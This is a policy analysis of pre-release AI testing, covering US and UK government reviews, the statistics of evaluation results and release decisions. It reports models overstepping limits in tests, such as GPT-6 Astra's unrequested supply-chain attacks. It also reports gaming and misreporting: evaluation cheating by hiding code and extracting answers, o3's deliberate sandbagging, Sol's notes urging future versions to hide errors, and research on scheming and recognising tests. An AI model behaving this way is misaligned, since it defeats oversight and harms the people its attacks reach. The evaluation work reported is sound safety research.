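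Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These centres work under long-term agreements with a government sponsor. Her examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies with the necessary clearances would still make the final decision, as they do in the government's existing programme for authorising cloud services.

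The NSA's expertise in hacking is a good reason to let it build the test, but a weaker reason to let it check its own work. Its director must consult several other officials, but they all answer to the same president. A defender of the order could object that another assessor would slow down a review that lasts 30 days at most. Liu accepts that her plan would take time and resources, but she thinks this is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

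Liu's plan has a weakness too, because the centres are independent of the developers but not of the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. She counts their working relationships with the agencies as an advantage. A centre could probably tell the NSA that a task was badly designed or that a model had been given too few attempts, but it would find it much harder to report that the director had designated a model for political reasons.

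Hickok notes that the scheme also has no role for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The scheme doesn't require officials to give Congress unclassified summaries, and the public can't obtain the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. Under section 5, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't rely on it to challenge a designation. A yearly summary for Congress would be an easy improvement, because the number of models tested and the number designated would be of very little use to an attacker.

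### The advantage of having read the rules

A company that has read the framework can plan a launch around what the government will ask for, while competitors who haven't seen it have to guess. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish the document. In a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, they argued that secrecy entrenches the largest developers. Stan also cites a Semafor report that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions.

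The government has serious reasons for keeping the test secret. Hickok, a critic of the order, grants that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Publishing the test would also make it easier to cheat, because a developer that wanted to avoid designation could train its model to fail the published tasks while keeping its general hacking ability.

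This reply is a good reason to keep the benchmark's tasks secret, and a reasonable one for the exact threshold, but it doesn't justify withholding the framework. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how the government promises to protect a company's trade secrets, or what a hospital must do to become a trusted partner. Details of how the models are stored might be worth withholding, but officials could black those out and publish the rest.

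Because the process is voluntary, a small firm whose models are far below the threshold can ignore rules it has not seen, and the secrecy does it little harm. The secrecy is a bigger problem for developers of capable open-weight models. Nobody can recall the weights once they are public, so defenders can get a head start only before publication. These developers need to know early whether the government expects to see their models, and for how long. Axios reported that officials discussed open-source models on 4 August, but its sources did not elaborate.

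### Choosing the trusted partners

With early access to a covered model, a security firm can find flaws weeks before its competitors, and a bank can repair its systems before criminals get the same tool. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that letting the government help choose who gets that access could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, as Tom's Hardware reported. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes his concern more concrete.

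*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes a hypothetical case in which the administration secretly accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejects the Democratic National Committee. The paper gives no evidence that this has happened, but no public rule would forbid it.

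The obvious defence of the order is that it is voluntary. Officials "collaborate" with the developer on the choice of partners, and a developer that dislikes the government's list can leave the scheme and use its own. A compulsory scheme would also be legally weak. An article in Just Security explains that the administration would need either an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new law from Congress. The courts would soon block a compulsory scheme that lacked plausible statutory backing.

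Events in June weaken this defence, even though they came before the framework was complete. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them, according to the Center for American Progress. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release and that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) goes further and says the government had vetted the partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

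The Center for American Progress concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". That seems too strong for the order itself, which lets a developer decline at every stage, but it is a more accurate description of a developer's overall position. A company that refuses the NSA can't be sure that another department won't use a different power against it, and OpenAI had just seen this happen to a competitor. The think tank itself accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate, and GPT-5.6's broad release was delayed by only about two weeks.

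Anthropic might have had a good case in court. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, export-control law is an awkward fit for restricting a model. The Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access alone to controlled information is not a "release" of it, and in May 2025 the bureau rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. But a lawsuit can easily last longer than a model's commercial life, so a developer has good reason to accept a short delay even if it expects to win.

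Liu's second proposal would help here without revealing anything about the test. After consulting the NSA and the cybersecurity agency, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. If the criteria covered companies that maintain hospital record systems, for instance, a rejected company of that kind could show that officials had accepted a similar one. However, the order does not provide anywhere to take such a complaint.

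## What does the UK AI Security Institute test, and what does its access depend on?

UK AISI tests how much frontier models could help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons. It also tries to break their safeguards and checks whether they go beyond their instructions. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. Its access also depends on the US government. In September 2026 it emerged that the White House had asked American developers to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. A British minister announced in October that the institute would keep its access.

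### What the institute tests and publishes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it researches what advanced AI can do, and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks. In December 2025, looking back on the year it changed its name, AISI wrote that it had shifted to a "clearer, more focused remit". The focus is still fairly wide. In 2026 its staff published studies of fraud, sabotage by AI systems, and whether a chatbot admits to being an AI when asked.

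Much of the institute's work is trying to make models misbehave. In May, a New York Times reporter watched four of its experts try to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). When the chatbot refused, they turned to their own algorithm.

Developers take part through separate voluntary arrangements. UK AISI expanded its research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a collaboration with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day CAISI announced its own agreement with the company. It also works with OpenAI and Anthropic. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, but the White House still asked developers to make the British wait.

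The institute publishes some of its results, usually after the model is out. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. The time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. The report makes no policy recommendations, and its headline findings on biology concern AI systems in general.

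The institute discloses much more about hacking, including scores for named American models. It also publishes findings that reflect badly on its own tests. In July 2026, it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### An attack on a simulated company network

The institute's simpler cyber tests are hacking challenges that each require a particular skill. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved the expert-level challenges 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had solved one before April 2025. But a real attacker has to carry out dozens of actions in sequence across many machines, and a model that is good at each action can still fail to complete the sequence.

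To measure this, the institute built The Last Ones, the 32-step simulation that it and CAISI later used to test Kimi K3. The testers gave Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack. It was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The attempts were uneven. Three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. So in most attempts, Mythos Preview got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 usually did.

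This test measures how far a model can get through a long attack without help, once someone has ordered the attack and provided a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the institute said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. But the test may understate the danger, because the model was still improving as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

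In May the institute tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, luck may explain part of the rise from three to six. The result on Cooling Tower, a second network that simulates an industrial control system, is stronger evidence of improvement. The April version never completed it because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems around the industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint finished it in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

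Both checkpoints were called Mythos Preview. Anyone who relied in May on the April result would have underestimated the model. This is a reason for evaluators to record exactly which version they tested.

By then the institute needed harder tests. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route through it. On 1 December it reported that two OpenAI models had solved the network the first time it was used. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 per successful run, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, at a median cost of $429.

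| Results published in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Attempts that finished it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
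| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The institute called the December results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). However, a configuration error had started the Astra models, without login details, further inside the network than the testers intended, so the runs show little about whether the models could have broken in from outside. Peter Haigh is deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the harder networks. He said the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, but added that the test network may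 be more secure than many real ones.

### An attack nobody asked for

In the network tests, the testers tell the model to attack. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI ran a different test to see whether the model would attack targets without permission.

The testers asked Astra to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and watched whether it stayed within the evaluation's limits. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated the computers, websites and people Astra dealt with, so it could not harm a real system. This precaution mattered because in July agents in one of the institute's own tests had acted against real people and organisations over the live internet. The testers also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI uses to block hacking, to see what the model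 would attempt without them.

Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5's result is weaker evidence than the other two because the model took a smaller set of tests, as Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes.

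The institute rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on a simulated internet target. In some runs, Astra wrote in its reasoning that an action was out of bounds and then took it anyway.

The way the testers handled requests for permission makes the figure harder to interpret. Astra often requested permission before attacking, which neither of the older models ever did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic. A human supervisor would presumably have said no, which might have prevented some of those attacks. But companies often run agents unsupervised, where a vague automatic reply may be the only answer an agent gets.

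The institute's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. It thinks the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The 29.2% therefore measures Astra's inclinations in a particular set of staged situations. It can't be used to predict how often customers would see an attack, since OpenAI designed the product's safeguards to block this behaviour, and it doesn't show whether the attacks would work on real software. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable than either percentage alone, and it is worrying because the newer model was also better at hacking.

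The institute published these findings on 28 September, about three weeks after Astra's release. By then, the institute's access to the next models was in doubt.

### The events of September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not given the model to UK AISI, although similar American organisations had received it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that by 9 September people in Britain feared that only Washington would end up reviewing frontier models.

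Anthropic said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Bloomberg reported that the company had offered no explanation for the decision.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He wrote that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra, and that its "trusted relationships" let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". The Cabinet Office gave a similar answer and did not criticise Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

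On 24 September Politico reported a possible cause. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to review the models and make sure American systems were secure before partners got them. "Because they're American companies", the official said, adding that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

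A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the request had been made, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Publicly, the British government played the matter down and said the institute continued to work closely with Washington and both companies. Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering these models too.

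Mint writes that Anthropic "appears" to have followed the White House's request, but the reports do not say when the White House made it, and Anthropic has not publicly confirmed that it withheld Mythos 5.1 for that reason. The official's claim about "every" frontier model is also hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra before its release, unless American agencies had finished with Astra first. In that case, the policy put British testers second, which could still mean that they got a model after its launch.

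### What has happened since

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech that Britain had worked with the US government to keep the institute's pre-release access to the most powerful models. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

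When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). But he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models.

OpenAI, at least, seems to have resumed sharing. It said in December that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. It is unclear whether UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. On 1 December, the institute had Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models and said it planned to test other companies' models.

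### What the institute loses when others control its access

An evaluator that relies on developers' consent cannot choose which models it tests. De Zoete replies that the institute sees enough leading models to follow the frontier as a whole. For general warnings about hacking he is probably right, because a British hospital has to prepare for what the best models can do, and Astra shows that about as well as Mythos 5.1 would. The argument is much weaker for safeguards and behaviour, which differ from model to model. Astra carried out unrequested attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the same company made both, so Astra's result cannot show how Mythos 5.1 behaves.

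Delayed testing also does harm. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, which developers can fix before customers are exposed to them. If British testers have to wait for American agencies to finish, they may find such faults only after the product is on sale.

The US government has a serious reason for going first. If a new model can find unknown flaws in American systems, each additional organisation with access adds some risk until somebody fixes those flaws, and the institute's own July incident shows that testers can cause harm. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, so making British testers wait gives British defenders less warning.

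The June restrictions on Anthropic's models were stricter than the September request. They applied even to the company's own foreign employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a shift towards "ad hoc government control". A foreign evaluator can't plan its work around such decisions.

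Parliament could give the institute a right to test any model on sale in Britain, but that right would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. A developer could also respond to such a law by launching later in Britain, or not at all. And if the US government forbade an American company from sharing a model that the institute had a right to test, the company would have to disobey one of the two governments.

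Depending on companies for access could also make the institute reluctant to criticise them, since it has to ask them for their next models. There is no sign of this in the Astra case. The institute published the 29.2% figure four days after the White House request became public, when it had strong reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

### What a second government's test adds

Two teams that design their tests separately are less likely to miss the same fault. Suppose American and British testers would each miss a particular fault 30% of the time. Both would miss it 9% of the time if their errors were independent, but nearly 30% of the time if they ran identical tests. The actual benefit of a second team is somewhere in between, because the two institutes share methods and sometimes test together.

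A second evaluation can change the estimate of how far Chinese models lag. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier across five fields. UK AISI tested only hacking, and found that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Hacking was one of V4 Pro's weakest areas in CAISI's tests, so UK AISI might have been expected to find a longer lag than CAISI did. The two institutes used different tests, and CAISI's lower token limits may have held V4 Pro back. Officials preparing for dangerous skills to appear in models that anyone can download should plan for a lag of four months as well as eight.

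UK AISI is the main government source of public test results on American models, because CAISI has published little about them since 2024. Other countries use those results. After the April test of Mythos Preview, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many governments were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

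Britain has interests of its own. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to encourage AI development as well as make it safe, and his ministers secured the institute's access partly by courting the companies it tests. But unlike the US Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, they have no stake in showing that American AI dominates.

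## How much can a test before release show?

A model that completes a task without cheating in a pre-release test can do that task, at least under the test's conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn the ability out. Claims of safety are harder to support because they depend on harm not occurring, and a harm that never appears in a few hundred runs may still occur rarely.

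### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose testers give an agent 300 tasks and it stays within its instructions every time. If the agent's true rate of misbehaviour is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. It is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

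If an agent misbehaves in none of 300 test runs, testers can be 95% confident that its rate of misbehavior is below about 1%. They still could not rule out a rate near 1%, which would mean about 10,000 cases in a million uses. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 runs without misbehavior.

Some behaviour is that rare. In a March 2026 post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research looked for "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. A test of 300 runs would miss behaviour 97% of the time at the first rate and 91% of the time at the second. Metagaming is not harmful in itself, as the researchers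 point out, but harmful behaviour could be just as rare.

Testers repeat long, expensive tasks far fewer than 300 times. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on UK AISI's simulated company network, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 7% to 65% for its success rate. UK AISI reported in May that the newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten, which gives an interval of about 26% to 88%.

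These intervals overlap widely. If the two checkpoints were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the newer one would get at least six of the successes about 18% of the time. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. The institute would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%.

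The results are much better evidence that both checkpoints can take over such a network. Even if the success rate were 7%, the bottom of the April interval, an attacker who made 30 independent attempts unnoticed would have an almost 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

### When test runs do not resemble real use

The calculation for the 300 clean runs assumes that they are independent and that the tasks are a fair sample of what the agent will meet after release, but neither assumption is safe. If the testers wrote ten scenarios and ran each one 30 times, and the agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the 300 runs give only ten independent results and the upper bound is 26%. In practice the agent's behaviour varies somewhat between repeats, so the true bound would lie between 1% and 26%.

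Customers also make requests that no tester thought of, and developers connect released models to new tools. Even testing a representative sample of requests wouldn't help much against an attacker, who looks for the one request in 10,000 that works and then repeats it.

On 9 September 2026, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning applies to every system card, and OpenAI should have included it in the original version.

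### Too little time and too few tokens

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Testers write instructions, supply tools, fix whatever breaks and decide how long the model may keep trying. With only a few days, they can run a ready-made set of tasks but have little time to fix it if it doesn't suit the model. Apollo Research had roughly three days with GPT-6 Astra, according to a second-hand account in a blog post by the software company MindStudio.

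The best evidence on weak elicitation concerns token limits. For *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI ran frontier models on the same tasks with larger and larger token budgets. The models solved about 8% of its narrower hacking tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at one million would have recorded all of those tasks as failures. Some of them took up to 50 million.

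A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A task of one minute takes thousands of tokens and a task of one hour takes millions. The institute also estimated the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For frontier models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about two hours to 14.

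Newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones, so testing every model with the same small budget can also make a new model look hardly better than its predecessor. In the institute's tests over the past year, the trend in models' hacking ability was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

In a separate paper on its simulated networks, UK AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%. The person running the model needed no particular expertise to do this.

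More tokens do not raise scores on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. Gains seem largest when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. UK AISI recommends reporting scores as a curve across token budgets. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is a lower bound on the model's ability.

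### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a scenario looked like a test of alignment, or whether it would behave as its developer intends. In a September 2025 paper, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that such reasoning affected how often the model misbehaved.

For the March 2026 post, researchers at the two organisations examined checkpoints from a stage of o3's training before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. The model probably learned to do this because thinking about the grader helps it earn a high grade.

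Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In many of the scenarios, o3 often reasoned about its graders and still misbehaved at a high rate. In one scenario, the model learned that a high score on a set of questions would stop the company deploying it. The released o3 sandbagged, or deliberately scored badly, in 10.8% of these samples, up from 1.7% before safety training. A capability test can therefore give too low a score even when the testers have done everything right.

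*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors.

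The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores are closer to an upper limit on what models notice than to a measure of how often they notice it unprompted. The study also assumes that the models answer honestly, and it doesn't test whether they act on what they notice. It recommends reporting how recognisable each test is alongside the result. That would take evaluators little effort, and readers would know which clean results to treat with caution.

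Models can recognize that they are being tested, and this has already spoiled at least one pre-release test. Apollo Research found no serious misalignment in Claude Opus 4.6, but the model said so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* quotes Apollo's statement. Apollo was right to report that its test was inconclusive, since a reader could easily have taken "no serious misalignment found" for a pass.

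A model that mentions tests less often is not necessarily easier to assess. GPT-5.6 Sol showed awareness of an alignment test in 16% of Apollo's samples, according to Forkast, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised them without saying so.

METR (2026) applied similar reasoning to misbehaviour in its evaluation of Sol, published on 26 June. It found the model's open cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring, because they suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. On this view, even a good result is hard to trust, and more tests of the finished model won't show whether it behaves well or hides its misbehaviour. METR thinks finding out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

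### What the final checkpoint may not show

*Metagaming matters* gives an example of what outside testers can miss when they see only the finished model. In one scenario, an agent under strong pressure to meet a goal records values above a permitted limit and can falsify the log. A late checkpoint from o3's capability training misbehaved in 95.2% of samples, and the released model in 0.7%. References to graders and oversight also fell, from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%.

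This may mean that safety training worked, and a customer would prefer the released model. But o3 may instead have learned to reason about oversight without showing that reasoning. The researchers could not yet tell which explanation was right, and a tester with only the final checkpoint would not have known to investigate.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains when this gap becomes dangerous. Its concern is "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A scheming model can pass a test of the final checkpoint only if it is good at judging when to act on those goals and testers cannot follow its reasoning. Testing an earlier checkpoint might still reveal the scheming.

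Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test checkpoints throughout training, examine the data and rewards that shaped the model, and review how the developer responded to warning signs. Suppose a developer notices alarming passages in a model's reasoning and adds training examples with more acceptable reasoning. Doing this once may be harmless, but many rounds may teach the model to write reassuring things. An evaluator couldn't tell from the final checkpoint how many rounds there had been.

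Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and it hopes to do these assessments itself. Still, its proposal has a practical advantage over testing at the end, because outsiders can work during training and need not delay the launch. Embedded evaluators could see some of this material. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI would try the idea with four organisations.

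Developers also have reason to test models earlier, because their staff use them before launch. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during its training that advised future versions to hide errors from the user. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. Testing at this stage is better than testing just before release, though OpenAI is still evaluating its own model.

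### Cheating, and the three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, while cheating usually makes it look more capable. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case where cheating made a result almost unusable.

METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes an expert, fits a curve that predicts the model's success from that time, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take a person between a few minutes and a day.

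METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method as cheating. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests used to grade its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then calculated the horizon in three ways.

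| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The estimates differ so much because a strong model solves most of the short tasks, so its results on the long ones largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is an extrapolation far beyond the tasks in the test, which take a day at most.

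Counting cheating as failure shows what Sol achieved within the rules, but it probably understates Sol's ability, since Sol might also have been able to complete the tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with software work it didn't do. But getting at hidden source code also takes some skill, and a security official might reasonably want to count it.

METR considers none of the figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and that its ability to improve AI was below the level OpenAI's policy treats as critical. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible, but it depended partly on the developer's own numbers because the independent measurement had failed.

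Sol is an extreme case of a common problem. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time in the institute's hacking tests, according to an automated monitor that read the test records. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. When testers questioned the models afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their visible reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

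The institute's staff read the records by hand before publishing capability scores, and to the best of their knowledge no cheating has inflated those scores. They can only rule out cheating they can recognise, and the institute expects cheating to become harder to spot as models improve. It also warns that pressure to work quickly may leave outside evaluators too little time for such checks.

CAISI found a simpler kind of cheating on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges taken from past competitions. Agents searched the internet for published solutions and copied the answers. Besides reviewing the records, CAISI recommends closing loopholes and giving models clear rules. These changes make scores easier to compare but can make the test less realistic. For example, cutting off the internet to prevent copying removes a tool that a real attacker would have.

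### What another tester adds

Repeating a test reduces the error due to chance. If a second institute runs another 300 independent tasks and the agent again stays within its instructions, the upper bound falls from 1% to 0.5%. But if the agent behaves well because it recognises both sets of tasks as tests, the bound applies only to tests it recognises. Similar tasks from a third institute would make that estimate more precise without showing how the agent behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

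If two teams work under the same token limit, both will miss the tasks that are too long for it. If both can access only the final checkpoint, they will also miss whatever happened before it.

A second tester adds the most by changing something that might have caused the first result, such as the tasks, the token budget or the access. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI tested alignment and how well people can monitor the model, and Apollo Research tested for sandbagging, according to the contents list of OpenAI's system card. METR measured the length of software tasks. Together they tested more than any one of them could have, but none could confirm another's result because each measured something different.

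An evaluator's access to a model can matter as much as its methods. UK AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had to leave both models out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating. An evaluator with full access could have run the same tests and included both models in that analysis.

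## How does a finding about dangerous capability become a decision to release?

After a test finds a dangerous capability, someone still has to decide how dangerous it is, whether the safeguards contain it, who should get the model, and whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The developers of American frontier models make all of these judgements, usually under policies they wrote. Governments and outside evaluators supply some of the evidence. In June 2026 the US government also intervened after the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was off the market for about 18 days.

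### From a test result to a launch

Developers' policies rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in either of two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

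| Step | Who supplies the evidence | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the capability | The developer, with some tests by governments and outside evaluators | Outside testers, for the tasks they have time to run |
| Comparing it with a threshold | The developer, using its own definition | No outsider. The NSA applies a separate, classified threshold |
| Showing that safeguards hold | The developer, the testers it hires, and government institutes | The same testers, for the attacks they try |
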